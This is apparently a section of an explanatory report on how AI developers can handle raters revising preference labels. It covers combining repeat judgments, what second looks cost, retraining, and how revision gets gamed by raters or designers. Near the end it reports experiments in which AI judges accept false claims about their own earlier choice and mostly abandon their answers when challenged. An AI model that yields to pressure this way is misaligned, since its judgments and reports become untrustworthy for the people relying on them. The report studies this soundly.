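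A developer can test whether such changes depend on the order in which raters read the arguments. One group reads the case for allowing the reply and then the case against it, and another group reads the same texts in the opposite order. If about half of each group ends up calling the reply harmful, the order made no difference, which is some evidence that the considered verdicts are stable. If 65% of those who read the case against last call the reply harmful, but only 35% of those who read it first do, most raters are siding with whichever text they read last. With 200 raters in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about ten points. Agreement between the groups still wouldn't prove the verdict right, since both texts could leave out the same consideration.

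It also matters who the colleague is. An argument from a designer is an instruction if the rater's job is to extend the designers' judgment, but if the rater is there to supply independent evidence, it makes that evidence less independent. Coyne makes this criticism of a chat channel in which Anthropic's researchers discussed hard cases with their raters, but allows that the channel may have been necessary in practice. If the raters are a panel with authority, they may persuade each other, but the designers shouldn't be the only ones who get to speak.

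Suppose a rater picks reply A, changes to B on reflection, and then goes back to A. A rule that always gives later answers more weight would favor A as the most considered judgment. But the rater could always reflect again, and the rule gives no reason to stop at the third judgment.

Suppose replies A and B are equally likely to be the better one before anyone looks, the rater's first answer is right 70% of the time, and each later answer is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. If the rater answers A, then B, then A, the chance that A is better is 70%, the same as after the first answer, because the second and third answers cancel out. If the rater had answered A all three times, the chance would be about 97%. So the final A should count as one uncertain judgment, however long the rater took to reach it.

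That calculation assumes that the rater learned nothing between answers. If they changed to B because of a drug interaction and returned to A after finding that it doesn't apply to this medicine, the third answer corrects the second and should count. The developer needs the rater's reasons to tell this case from one where the rater learned nothing, because the sequence of answers is the same in both.

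In Evans's pilot, people switched sides less often as time went on. In the political task, their answers moved from one side of 50% to the other in 12% of cases at the second step, 11% at the third and 5% at the fourth, and the estimation task showed much the same pattern. Most people apparently settle on an answer, but participants usually left much of the longer time limits unused, so some may just have stopped working on the question.

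A rater who keeps switching without any new reason may be in SuperReasoner's position, with values that don't rank the two replies. What the developer should do then depends on the rater's role. If raters extend the designers' judgment, a designer can decide. If they sit on a panel with authority, the rater's vote when voting closes counts, like anyone else's. If the rater is supplying evidence, the developer should record a tie, because a form that accepts only A or B would record a preference the rater doesn't have.

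## How should training use two judgments, and which comparisons deserve a second look?

When a rater has answered the same comparison twice, the developer has to decide how to train on the two answers. The developer could use the latest answer, use the first, or drop the pair if the answers differ. It could also combine both answers into a soft label, which records a probability, such as 0.7 for reply B, instead of a single choice. The best rule depends mainly on how often each answer is right. The developer must separately decide whether second answers are worth paying for, because the same money could buy judgments of new pairs.

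The calculations below apply only when one reply is better than the other. If a rater finds two limericks equally funny, no rule can extract a preference from their answers.

### Four rules for the same two answers

Suppose a rater's immediate judgments are right 80% of the time and their considered judgments 90% of the time. Suppose too that the errors are independent, so a rater who got a pair wrong the first time is no more likely than usual to get it wrong again. On average, 100 pairs will then turn out like this:

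| Immediate judgment | Considered judgment | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 |
| Wrong | Right | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 |

The two answers differ on 26 pairs, and the considered answer is right on 18 of them (69%). When the answers match, they are right on 72 of 74 pairs (97%).

Using the latest answer makes 90 of the 100 labels correct, compared with 80 using the first. Dropping the pairs with conflicting answers leaves 74 labels that are 97% accurate, but discards 18 correct second answers. Soft labels keep all 100 pairs, assigning a probability of 0.97 to the chosen reply when the answers match and 0.69 to the reply chosen after reflection when they don't.

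If the considered judgments are also right only 80% of the time, either answer is equally likely to be right when the two differ, so using the latest answer gains nothing. The second answers still help under the other two rules, because matching answers are right 94% of the time.

A developer can combine any number of answers by giving each one a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that it is right. The weight is about 1.4 for an answer that is right 80% of the time and 2.2 for one that is right 90% of the time. Adding the weights when the two answers match gives 3.6, and subtracting the smaller from the larger when they differ gives 0.8. Score gaps of 3.6 and 0.8 in the Bradley-Terry formula correspond to the same 97% and 69%.

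For the ibuprofen pair, the rater chose A and then, on reflection, B. The reward model had given A a 73% chance of winning, so each rule would change the gap between the scores differently:

| Rule | Training label | Push on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| The first answer stands | A | 0.27 towards A |
| The latest answer wins | B | 0.73 towards B |
| Drop the pair | None | None |
| Soft label | 0.69 for B | 0.42 towards B |

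Unlike dropping the pair, a soft label of 0.5 would still push the scores 0.23 towards B, because training on it pulls the two scores together. That is correct if the rater finds the replies equally good. But if one reply is clearly better and the developer doesn't know which, the model learns a tie that doesn't exist, so dropping the pair is better.

Soft labels can also weaken a well-supported preference in the reward model. Suppose many other comparisons have trained the model to score B 3 points above the other reply, which implies a 95% chance that a rater prefers B. Training on a label of 0.69 would shrink that gap, although the rater's wavering on one pair is weak evidence that the replies are close. The developer can avoid this by recording a plain B and giving the pair less weight in training.

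*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) tested something similar on 12 datasets, using small classifiers and simulated mistakes. Each item got five labels, which were either reduced to a majority vote or all kept, with one weighted copy of the item for each label. When 60% of the labels were right, the weighted copies did at least as well as the vote on every dataset and better on most. At 80%, they had no advantage. A vote can't settle a disagreement between only two answers, so keeping both in a soft label probably matters more in that case.

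All of this requires the developer to know how accurate the answers are, which can't be determined from repeat agreement alone. The 68% agreement in the memory study could come from two answers that are each right 80% of the time, or from a first answer that is right 70% of the time and a second that is right 95% of the time. When the answers differ, the second answer is right half the time in the first case and 89% of the time in the other.

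Checking the changes themselves is more direct. An expert could judge 200 pairs on which raters changed their answer. If the later answer is right on 138 of them, the soft label should be 0.69, give or take about 0.06. The same calculation gives a label of about 0.67 for the psychology students' changed exam answers and about 0.6 for the medical candidates'.

### The price of a second look

Information theory offers a common unit for comparing second looks with new judgments. One bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. A judgment that is right with probability p supplies

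1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which comes to 1 for a judgment that is always right and 0 for a coin toss. An immediate judgment at 80% supplies 0.28 bits and a considered one at 90% supplies 0.53.

A second look at the same pair adds less because the first answer has already removed some of the uncertainty. After an answer that is 80% reliable, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain. If an answer that is 90% reliable follows, the developer ends up 97% sure in 74 cases out of 100, with 0.18 bits left, and 69% sure in the other 26, with 0.89 bits left. On average, 0.36 bits remain, so the second look removes 0.36 bits.

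If a quick judgment of a new pair costs 50 cents, each alternative is worth buying up to the price at which it supplies as many bits per dollar:

| What the developer buys | Bits | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| Quick judgment of a new pair, 80% reliable | 0.28 | 50 cents |
| Second look at an old pair, 80% reliable | 0.18 | 33 cents |
| Second look at an old pair, 90% reliable | 0.36 | 64 cents |
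| Considered judgment of a new pair, 90% reliable | 0.53 | 95 cents |

A second look that is no more reliable than the first is worthwhile only if it costs at least a third less than a new judgment. That might be realistic the same afternoon, when the rater remembers both replies, but three weeks later they will have to reread everything. A more reliable second look can be worthwhile even if it costs up to 29% more than a quick new judgment.

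The last row of the table weighs against revision. If careful judging takes a rater the same time on any pair, spending that time on a new pair gives the developer about 50% more information than spending it on a second look. At 80 cents, for example, a considered judgment of a new pair is better value than quick judgments, but a second look is worse value. Many developers would therefore do better to give raters more time for their first judgment.

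However, new pairs cost money to prepare, which Sheng and colleagues count separately from the cost of labelling. At 80% reliability, if a first and second look each cost 50 cents, the second look breaks even with a new pair once the pair costs about 26 cents to prepare. A developer can generate two chatbot replies for much less than that, but may have to pay a nurse several dollars for a realistic medical prompt.

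### When the rater makes the same mistake twice

Raters often repeat their errors, for instance because they have never heard of the ibuprofen interaction.

If the accuracies stay at 80% and 90% but the rater gets 8 pairs in 100 wrong both times instead of 2, the rater is right both times on 78 pairs, corrects a mistake on 12 and changes a right answer to a wrong one on 2. Matching answers are then right only 91% of the time, so a soft label of 0.97 would be too high. When the answers differ, the second is right 86% of the time, because the rater rarely abandons a correct answer. The second look adds 0.26 bits instead of 0.36, and its break-even price falls from 64 cents to 46, which is less than the price of a quick judgment of a new pair.

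The loss is greater when the second look is no more accurate than the first. If each answer is right 80% of the time and the rater gets 12 of 100 pairs wrong both times instead of 4, the second look adds only 0.06 bits and is worth about 12 cents.

The developer can reduce the overlap by hiding the first answer, supplying a missing fact or asking someone else. A second rater who is also right 80% of the time but tends to make different mistakes comes closer to adding the full 0.18 bits. Sheng and colleagues also assume independent errors, though they expect real labellers' mistakes to be correlated.

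### Relabelling in machine learning research

Bits measure what the developer learns about one pair, but a reward model has to generalise to pairs that nobody has judged. Twenty judgments of the ibuprofen pair give no information about how to explain a tenancy agreement. Researchers have therefore compared the two ways of spending a labelling budget by measuring how accurate the resulting models are.

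Sheng and colleagues found that relabelling items often works better than labelling new ones when labels are inaccurate or new items are expensive. When labels were 60% accurate and a new item cost three times as much to prepare as to label, taking the majority vote of five labels per item beat using single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. At 60% accuracy, relabelling 100 mushrooms was better than labelling new ones even when new ones were free to prepare. At 80% accuracy and starting from 50 mushrooms, labelling new ones was better.

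Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, use the task of learning who counts as a senior citizen to explain why the decision to relabel depends on the type of model. Suppose the right rule is "over 65". A model that can only learn one age cutoff will put it in about the right place even if many labels are wrong, so it benefits most from labels for new people close to 65. A model that can draw a separate boundary around every person will memorise the wrong labels, so it benefits from more accurate labels.

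In their simulations, relabelling helped most when workers were moderately accurate, at roughly 65% to 75%. Very accurate workers leave little to correct, and workers who are close to guessing need many votes to produce a reliable label. Relabelling also lost its advantage as budgets grew. Single labels produced better decision trees once the budget passed about 60,000 labels with 75% accurate workers, or about 4,000 with 55% accurate workers.

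These results don't clearly favour either choice for reward models. A large neural network can memorise wrong labels, and raters such as InstructGPT's often disagree, which both seem to be reasons to relabel. But preference datasets can be large, and a reward model usually starts from a language model already trained on a lot of text, so it may depend less on any single label than a decision tree trained from scratch.

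The case for second looks is much stronger for test data. Lin and colleagues consider high accuracy essential there because a developer uses the same few labels to judge every model. A thousand careful second looks at a test set may cost $640 and improve every later comparison between models.

### Swapping labels on close and clear pairs

So far this report has treated every pair as equally worth reopening. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), which also tested whether human raters notice that someone has swapped their choices, measured which wrong labels do the most damage. Wu trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with about 160,000 training comparisons, after swapping the chosen and rejected replies in some of them.

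In some runs Wu swapped labels at random. In others, Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the largest gap between the replies' scores, or the 30% with the smallest. The table shows how often the smaller model then preferred a different reply in a test pair from the one it preferred after training on the original labels:

| Labels swapped | Preferences that flipped |
|---|---|
| Random 10% | 11% |
| Random 30% | 20% |
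| Clearest 30% | 23% |
| Closest 30% | 40% |
| Random 50% | 44% |

Swapping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did almost as much damage as swapping half of all labels at random, which leaves nothing to learn from. In both models, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies nearly vanished when Wu swapped the closest pairs and mostly remained when Wu swapped the clearest.

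The usual measure of a reward model, how often it agrees with the labels in a test set, understated the damage from random swaps. Agreement fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%, because most of the model's changes in preference cancelled out. With 10% swapped, the model changed its preference on about 11 test pairs in 100. Since agreement fell by 0.9 points, about six of those changes were away from the recorded label and five were towards it.

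Wu also had each model pick the best of up to 64 replies to a prompt, then scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the picks improved on a random reply, and with 50% swapped they didn't improve on it. Yet the scores that models trained on swapped labels gave their picks kept rising as the number of replies increased.

Wu attributes the difference between close and clear pairs to the model learning disproportionately from close ones. The Bradley-Terry formula only partly supports this. A correct label on a clear pair, with a gap of 3, pushes the model with a force of 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a label on an evenly matched pair. But a wrong label on the clear pair pushes with a force of 0.95, so swapping labels on clear pairs might be expected to do more harm. Perhaps the obvious flaws that decide clear pairs also appear in many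 correctly labelled pairs, whereas the model can learn subtle distinctions only from close ones.

Wu's experiment probably overstates the harm from ordinary indecision. Wu swapped every label in the chosen group, but a rater who guesses on close pairs gets only half of them wrong. The result applies better to raters with a consistent bias, such as always choosing the friendlier of two similar replies.

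### Which pairs to reopen

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) and *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) also report better results from labelling new pairs that are close, meaning that their replies have similar predicted scores. But the 2024 experiments used a synthetic judge instead of people and assumed that every pair costs the same to label. People take longer to judge close pairs and are less reliable on them.

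The value of reopening a close pair therefore depends on what changes before the second look. If a rater is right on 60% of close pairs and no better on a second look, that look adds only 0.03 bits of information. If a pharmacist's note raises the rater's accuracy on the second look to 80%, it adds 0.27 bits, about as much as a quick judgment of a new pair. Close pairs deserve a second look when the developer can offer a new fact, a clearer guideline or a specialist. Otherwise, the developer can record a near-tie without a second look.

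A second look is even more useful on pairs with a specific sign of error. Suppose a rater chose the friendly ibuprofen reply but wrote that it "leaves out a dangerous interaction". Either the click or the reason is wrong, and a second look will probably show which. If half of the labels on such pairs are wrong and the second look is right 95% of the time, it supplies 0.71 bits of information, more than anything in the price table. A second look at an ordinary clear pair, where 95% of labels are already right, supplies 0.17 bits.

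A reward model's confident disagreement with the rater is a weaker sign. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared public preference datasets with an independent reward model, which agreed with only about 75% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4. People agree with those labels 59% to 68% of the time, so many of the labels the reward model disagreed with may well be wrong, but reward models make many mistakes too. The disagreement is therefore a reason to ask a person again. If the developer instead dropped or reversed every label that its reward model disagrees with, the next model would repeat the current one's errors.

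An automatic system for choosing pairs can also keep choosing the same few. Sheng and colleagues first tried sending extra labels to the items whose existing labels were most mixed. In the long run, this did worse than spreading the labels evenly, because the system kept returning to a few difficult items and never rechecked those whose first few labels happened to agree on the wrong answer. They did better by combining uncertainty about an item's labels with the model's uncertainty about the item, which gave an average accuracy of 79.5% across the 12 datasets, compared with 73.7% for spreading the labels evenly.

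Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016) describe a similar problem in *Re-Active Learning*. A system that always requests a label for the item with the most uncertain prediction can keep choosing the same item forever. Once an item has several matching labels, one more doesn't change the majority, so the model stays the same and the item is chosen again. Their alternative, impact sampling, estimates how many of the model's predictions would change under each possible next label, then picks an item with a large effect. They retrain the classifier twice to assess each candidate, which is feasible for a small classifier but far too slow for a large reward model. Limiting each pair to one second look is a cruder way to prevent endless repeats.

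### Predicting the considered judgment

If considered judgments are too expensive to collect for every pair, a developer could collect a few and predict the rest. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried this with the two tasks from Evans's pilot. Volunteers had 15 seconds to give a probability for each question about quantities, and could then change it during the next 60 seconds and again during a further 180. For political statements, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgments.

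The aim was to predict a person's slow judgment, whether or not it was right. To imitate a developer who can afford few of these, the team hid most of them from the prediction algorithms. In the hardest version, only 3% of the training cases still had a slow judgment, while 90% had just the fast one. The table shows the average squared error of the predictions, so lower is better:

| Prediction method | Quantities | Political statements |
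|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm, with 3% of slow judgments | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Best algorithm, with all slow judgments | 0.098 | 0.123 |

Fast judgments were a fairly good substitute for slow ones, since the algorithms kept about two-thirds of their improvement over guessing when nearly all the slow judgments were missing. But that improvement was small to begin with, especially for political statements. With all the data, the best algorithm pooled everyone's answers to a question without using the question's wording or the person's identity, so it would have been useless for a question that nobody had answered yet.

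Evans and colleagues blame their dataset for much of this. The fast and slow judgments were more alike than they had hoped, partly because people could stop early. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer in each task, so real differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the language models of the time couldn't learn which questions people would find difficult. The team recommends tasks that reward extra work more steadily, more answers from each person, and richer responses than a single probability.

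The problem with language models has probably shrunk a lot since 2018. Evans and colleagues also tested a predictor that was given the correct answer and predicted the average slow judgment for either true or false statements. Its error was about 0.11 on both tasks, which beat every real algorithm on the political statements. A current model that can check such statements online might come close to that error without any fast judgments. Similarly, a model with knowledge of ibuprofen and blood pressure medicine could often predict that a rater will switch to reply B after reading about the interaction.

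A developer would also have the advantage of knowing the rater's own fast answer to the question being predicted, which the 2018 team usually withheld from its algorithms. The predictor would then have to be more accurate than simply assuming that the rater won't change their mind, which is right 74% of the time in the example with 80% and 90% reliability. The developer should test this on pairs chosen at random for raters to reconsider, because pairs that raters chose to reopen would contain far too many changes.

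### Training again after labels change

Corrected labels affect a chatbot only through further training. A developer that uses DPO has to train the language model again with the corrected labels. A developer that uses a separate reward model has to retrain the reward model on them and then repeat the reinforcement learning, because the chatbot learned from the old scores.

Continuing to train the current model takes less compute than starting over, but some of the old labels' influence may remain. Suppose the model learned from a few hundred hasty judgments that friendly replies are better in general. Training on the corrected medical pairs will counter that preference in medical answers, but perhaps less elsewhere. Restarting from the model as it was before preference training removes the preference completely. Even then, any comparisons that raters made after the old labels were used in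 training will be of replies from a model those labels had shaped, and the new model may rarely write similar replies.

Anything else that depends on the labels has to be checked too, including rubrics that the developer checked against them and test sets that contain the same mistakes. If the test labels still rank friendly replies without warnings higher, the corrected model will look worse than the old one. The AI judge in PrivacyAlign is easier to fix because it reads the raters' labels each time it scores a draft, so a correction affects its next score. A model already trained on the old scores still has to be retrained.

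A few corrections rarely justify a new training run, so most developers can save them for the next scheduled one. They should keep both the rater's original judgment and the revised one. If an expert check later shows that raters' changes are right only half the time, the developer can switch to a different rule for using the two judgments and retrain without asking anyone again.

The UltraFeedback dataset shows how much a different scoring rule can change. Argilla, a data-labelling software company, sorted the dataset by score and noticed that some of the highest-scoring responses were bad. In most of these cases, GPT-4 had written a highly negative critique, but the recorded score was 10, the maximum. Argilla reported the bug and narrowed it down to about 2,000 examples.

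While work on a fix continued, Argilla ranked the responses by the average of GPT-4's separate ratings instead of the overall scores. This changed the preferred response in about half of the dataset. Wu attributes those changes to the bug, but by Argilla's account they came from switching to the other ratings, which affected sound examples as well as faulty ones.

Argilla then used DPO to train a new model, Notus, on the new labels, following the recipe for an earlier model called Zephyr. Notus beat Zephyr on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chatbot responses. The new labels avoided the bug but also relied on different ratings, so the result doesn't show how much fixing the bug alone would have helped. Argilla left open whether the repaired original scores would have worked better than the averages.

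## How can revision be gamed or biased?

When a developer trains a model on revised answers, anyone who can influence the revisions can influence the model. Raters may change their answers to earn more money. An interface may show them an incorrect record of what they chose, and designers may ask raters to revise only the labels the designers dislike. Other raters or an AI may talk someone out of a correct answer.

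### Raters who revise for the money

Suppose a developer pays two raters a bonus whenever they pick the same reply from a pair. If both judge honestly, are right 80% of the time and make independent errors, they agree on 68% of pairs. If both always pick the longer reply, they agree on every pair and earn more bonuses with less work.

Some payment rules try to prevent this by subtracting the rate at which the raters' answers match on unrelated pairs. A rater who always clicks the left-hand reply then gains nothing, because those clicks match on unrelated pairs too. But raters who always choose the longer reply match on only about 50% of unrelated pairs, as honest raters do, because the longer reply is on the left about half the time. After the subtraction, the raters who choose by length score 50 points and the honest raters score 18.

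Revision makes such bonuses even easier to earn. Raters who can see the majority's verdict before revising can copy it, and those whose bonus depends on consistency can recognise a repeated question and change their earlier answer to match. The developer should therefore lock the original answers and calculate agreement from those, even if it trains on the revised ones. This stops raters from raising their agreement scores through revision, but not from always choosing the longer reply.

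A developer can instead pay for accuracy on questions whose answers it already knows, mixed in with the others so that raters can't tell them apart. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a rule of this kind for workers who answer once and may skip questions. With a confidence threshold of 75%, each right answer multiplies the bonus by 1.33 (1 divided by 0.75), a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. A worker who is 60% sure of an answer should skip the question, because answering would multiply their expected bonus by 0.8. A worker who is 90% sure should answer, because that would multiply it by 1.2.

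### Paying people to correct themselves

Shah and Zhou (2016) extended this approach to revision in *No Oops, You Won't Do It Again*. Workers first answer all the questions. Where their answer differs from a reference answer, such as another worker's, they see the reference and can change their answer. The reference is sometimes wrong, so the payment has to encourage workers to fix their mistakes without rewarding those who answer at random and then copy the reference.

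A simplified example, with invented payments, shows the difficulty. Suppose the worker and the reference are each right 80% of the time, independently, and a question that was right from the start earns 10 cents. The developer could pay the same for a corrected answer, or only 6 cents:

| What the worker does | Average pay if a correction earns 10 cents | Average pay if it earns 6 cents |
|---|---|---|
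| Thinks about each question and keeps the answer | 8.0 cents | 8.0 cents |
| Answers at random, then copies the reference | 8.0 cents | 6.4 cents |

If a correct answer pays the same whether workers kept it or switched to it after seeing the reference answer, they earn nothing extra by thinking carefully about their first answer. Paying less for switched answers fixes that but also discourages honest corrections. Suppose a correct answer pays 10 cents if kept and 6 cents if switched to. A worker who now thinks the reference has a 60% chance of being right expects 3.6 cents from switching and 4 cents from staying, so they earn more by keeping an answer they think is wrong. Switching earns them more only if they are more than 62.5% sure of the reference.

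Shah and Zhou want a threshold above 50%, because it makes workers less likely to follow the reference without good reason. According to the reviews published by the machine learning conference ICML, they proved that no payment rule with such a threshold can reward honesty at both stages for every level of confidence. Their own rule therefore doesn't guarantee honest first answers from workers who are nearly undecided. It is also stricter than the example because it pays no bonus to workers who answer arbitrarily and then correct everything to match the reference.

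Shah and Zhou tested the idea only in simulations, which assumed that workers would make fewer errors at the second stage. One reviewer objected that the simulations didn't use the payment rule. In their reply, which ICML published along with the review, they said the simulations were meant to compare adding a second stage with hiring more workers, and assumed suitable incentives.

Kobayashi, Morita and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on Short- and Long-Term Effects of Self-Correction*, tested revision with workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing site who were paid a fixed fee of about $1. In one experiment, 196 people matched photographs of similar-looking birds. Half could reconsider each answer on their own, while the others also saw an answer from one of the best workers. Accuracy improved only in the group that saw the other worker's answer.

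In a second experiment, 191 people identified which of four artists had painted a picture. At the second stage they saw either the correct answer or a random one. Accuracy rose with correct answers and stayed the same with random ones. Workers had identified about 36% of paintings in a test beforehand, and a random answer would be right 25% of the time. Accuracy should therefore have fallen if everyone had copied the random answers, so most people evidently didn't copy them. But random suggestions are fairly easy to distrust, and a reference that is usually right and occasionally wrong might fool more people.

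Kobayashi and colleagues saw no sign of malicious behaviour, which suggests that a fixed fee can work without an elaborate bonus. A fixed fee removes the reason to copy, but also any financial reason to look carefully. A developer could pay raters for each second look, at the same rate whether they keep or change the answer, and include some questions with known answers to catch those who respond without looking. Even then, raters may avoid revising if they suspect that the developer counts changes as mistakes when deciding whom to rehire.

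### Charging for a hint

*Millionaire* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) let workers answer a question directly or click for a hint first, such as a description of the pylons on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The bonus is again multiplied by a factor for each known question. In the experiments, the factor was 1 for a right answer without a hint, about 0.62 for a right answer after a hint, and 0 for a wrong answer. With a starting bonus of $1 and three known questions, a worker who gets all three right earns $1 without hints, 62 cents with one hint and 24 cents with three.

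On Amazon's crowdsourcing site, workers with hints gave a larger share of right answers than workers who had no hints or could only skip. Workers with hints also completed 99% of the bridge questions, compared with 74% for workers who could only skip. The other groups had no hints, so the experiment doesn't show how much the payment rule contributed.

The price of a hint may be too high. A worker who is evenly split between two answers expects a payment factor of 0.5 from guessing. If a hint would make them 75% sure, they expect only 0.46 from using it. By this calculation, a worker who cares only about money should guess unless the hint would make them at least 81% sure. For the ibuprofen pair, this price would discourage a rater from opening a pharmacist's note that might correct them.

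Charging for hints provides some information about the workers. When Han and colleagues gave more weight to workers who used fewer hints, the error rate of five-worker votes on the bridge photographs fell from 38% to 30%, a difference of only two or three photographs out of 30. On a larger set of dog photographs, the error rate fell by half a percentage point.

All these payment rules work only for questions with right answers. A developer can check whether a rater knows about a drug interaction, but not whether the rater picked the funnier limerick. If the designers supply an "answer" anyway, they pay raters to guess the designers' taste.

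Raters can also have motives other than money. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people sometimes override their own judgment when they know their answers will train a system, because they want to teach it certain norms. A rater who thinks chatbots are too cautious could use a revise button to remove every label that favours a warning. Keeping the history would reveal the pattern, but a rater who had sincerely adopted a new standard would produce much the same pattern.

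### A false record of the rater's choice

An interface that lets raters revise their judgments usually reminds them what they chose. Wu tested whether people notice when that reminder is false. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, after they had picked a response, the next page showed the other one under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to explain why.

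People explicitly objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Earlier researchers had found it by secretly swapping photographs of faces that people had chosen between.

In one case, a participant picked a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star through the connection with the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

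Not everyone was fooled to that extent. AI raters, whose work Wu checked, classified the written reasons by which response they matched:

| What the written reason matched | Cases out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The participant said the response wasn't the one they had chosen | 18 |
| The response they had really chosen | 69 |
| The swapped response | 42 |
| Neither, because the reason was too vague | 71 |

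People clearly defended a choice they had never made in only 21% of cases. In another 35%, they seem to have explained their real choice from memory, perhaps without rereading the page. Nine participants raised no objection during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed at the time and not bothered to say so, or worked it out when asked.

The test also made swaps easy to miss. The page showed only one response, without its identifying letter or the other response for comparison. Participants may not have cared much about their choices, which matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Raters who can see both responses side by side, with their choice marked, would probably catch more errors.

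Still, the experiment suggests that many raters won't correct a false record. Such a record could easily arise by accident. If a developer stores only the letter "A" and later shows the replies in reverse order, the rater sees "You chose A" above the reply they had rejected. A rater who had picked the ibuprofen reply with the kidney warning might then confirm that they preferred the one without it. According to Wu, earlier experiments on faces and political attitudes found that such false feedback can also change what people choose later. Wu didn't test this with AI responses.

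A developer should store the text of the chosen reply and exactly what the rater saw, not just the reply's letter label. This prevents mix-ups when raters are reminded of their first choice, but even a correct reminder can sway raters who want to be consistent. To avoid that pressure and still learn which judgment the rater stands by, the developer could hide the first judgment and ask for a fresh one. If the two differ, the developer could then show both and ask the rater to settle on one or declare a tie. This takes longer, and the pressure to be consistent returns at the last step, but by then the developer has already recorded the fresh judgment.

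Replacing people with AI judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some had apparently been checking the claim against their written reasons. When Wu asked for a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still rejected the false claim nearly every time.

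Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When Wu told models that the other response was much better and suggested they reconsider, the typical model switched its answer 91% of the time. Wu mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may switch less often. But a developer who asks an AI judge "are you sure?" and records the new answer may only be measuring how easily the judge changes its answer when challenged.

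### Designers who reopen only what they dislike

Designers can change the overall result without persuading any rater, by choosing which judgments to reopen. Suppose raters have judged 1,000 pairs, each containing a friendly reply and a cautious one. They prefer the friendly reply in 500 pairs and the cautious reply in the other 500, but make independent errors 20% of the time, so 500 labels favour each kind.

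Designers can bias the results by choosing which labels raters revise. Suppose 1,000 labels are split evenly between a friendly reply and a cautious one, and the designers want a more cautious chatbot. They send back only the 500 labels that favour the friendly reply, hide the earlier answers, and keep whatever the raters say the second time. If 160 of these switch through noise alone, 660 labels will favour caution, although no rater has changed their mind. If the designers had reopened all 1,000, about 160 would have switched in each direction and the total favouring caution would have stayed at about 500.

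An accuracy check wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because 80% of the labels are right both before and after revision. The errors were evenly split at first, with 100 in each direction, but afterwards 180 favour the cautious reply and only 20 favour the friendly one. The developer has to count errors in each direction separately to notice the shift.

The retirement experiment showed that people rarely change an answer they can see unless something seems wrong with it, so showing raters their earlier answers would mean fewer labels change by chance. But if raters realise that the developer only sends back choices of the friendly reply, they may infer that it wants the cautious reply and start choosing that the first time.

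Reopening a random sample prevents this kind of selection and shows how often raters switch in each direction. But choosing only at random wastes money, because second looks are more valuable on pairs that show signs of error. A reasonable compromise is to set a rule in advance that doesn't depend on which reply the rater chose. For example, the developer could reopen every medical pair in which just one reply omits a needed warning, plus a random 5% of the rest.

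Even a neutral rule can be abused if the designers decide when to stop. They could run several rounds, each with a random sample, and keep the one whose result they like best. They should fix the number of rounds and the rule for combining answers beforehand, and keep the results of every round. Outsiders can't check this unless the developer shares the history, which commercial labs rarely do.

### Teaching raters how to judge

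Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied how to influence raters so that their judgments fit a training algorithm's assumptions about them. The raters compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move and gained 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal.

A rater can judge a clip by its partial return, which is the points earned within it, or by its regret, which is how far its decisions fell short of the best possible ones. These two measures can favour different clips. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal. In clip 1, it makes three moves away from the goal, collecting a coin on each, and ends eight moves away. In clip 2, it makes three moves straight towards the goal and ends two moves away.

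| | Points in the clip | Best total still possible, including the clip | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1: collects coins | 0 | 42 | 3 |
| Clip 2: heads for the goal | −3 | 45 | 0 |

Even if two raters value coins, moves and the goal in exactly the same way, a rater who judges by partial return prefers clip 1 and a rater who judges by regret prefers clip 2.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to push people towards a chosen method. Showing people the calculated partial return or regret brought their choices close to that method, and so did training them to use it. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant for only some methods and settings. In a follow-up, people trained in one setting had to apply the method in a new one, and the training had no effect for one of the methods. The researchers suspect that the task was too tiring.

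This kind of influence can be legitimate. An algorithm that relies on wrong assumptions about how raters judge will learn the wrong thing from honest answers, and explaining the question properly is part of good design. The team also meant to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves.

A developer could also use the same tools to produce whatever revisions it wants. It could collect raters' choices, train the raters to judge by regret, and then reopen only the comparisons where this favours the outcome it prefers. The raters' new answers would be sincere and consistent, but the raters would be answering a different question from the one they answered first.

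The methods in the study mostly lead to the same choice in ordinary comparisons of two chatbot replies, because each reply is a single step. The methods are more likely to lead to different choices for AI agents that take many steps. For example, a rater could judge an agent by how much of a booking it has completed so far or by whether each of its decisions was sensible.

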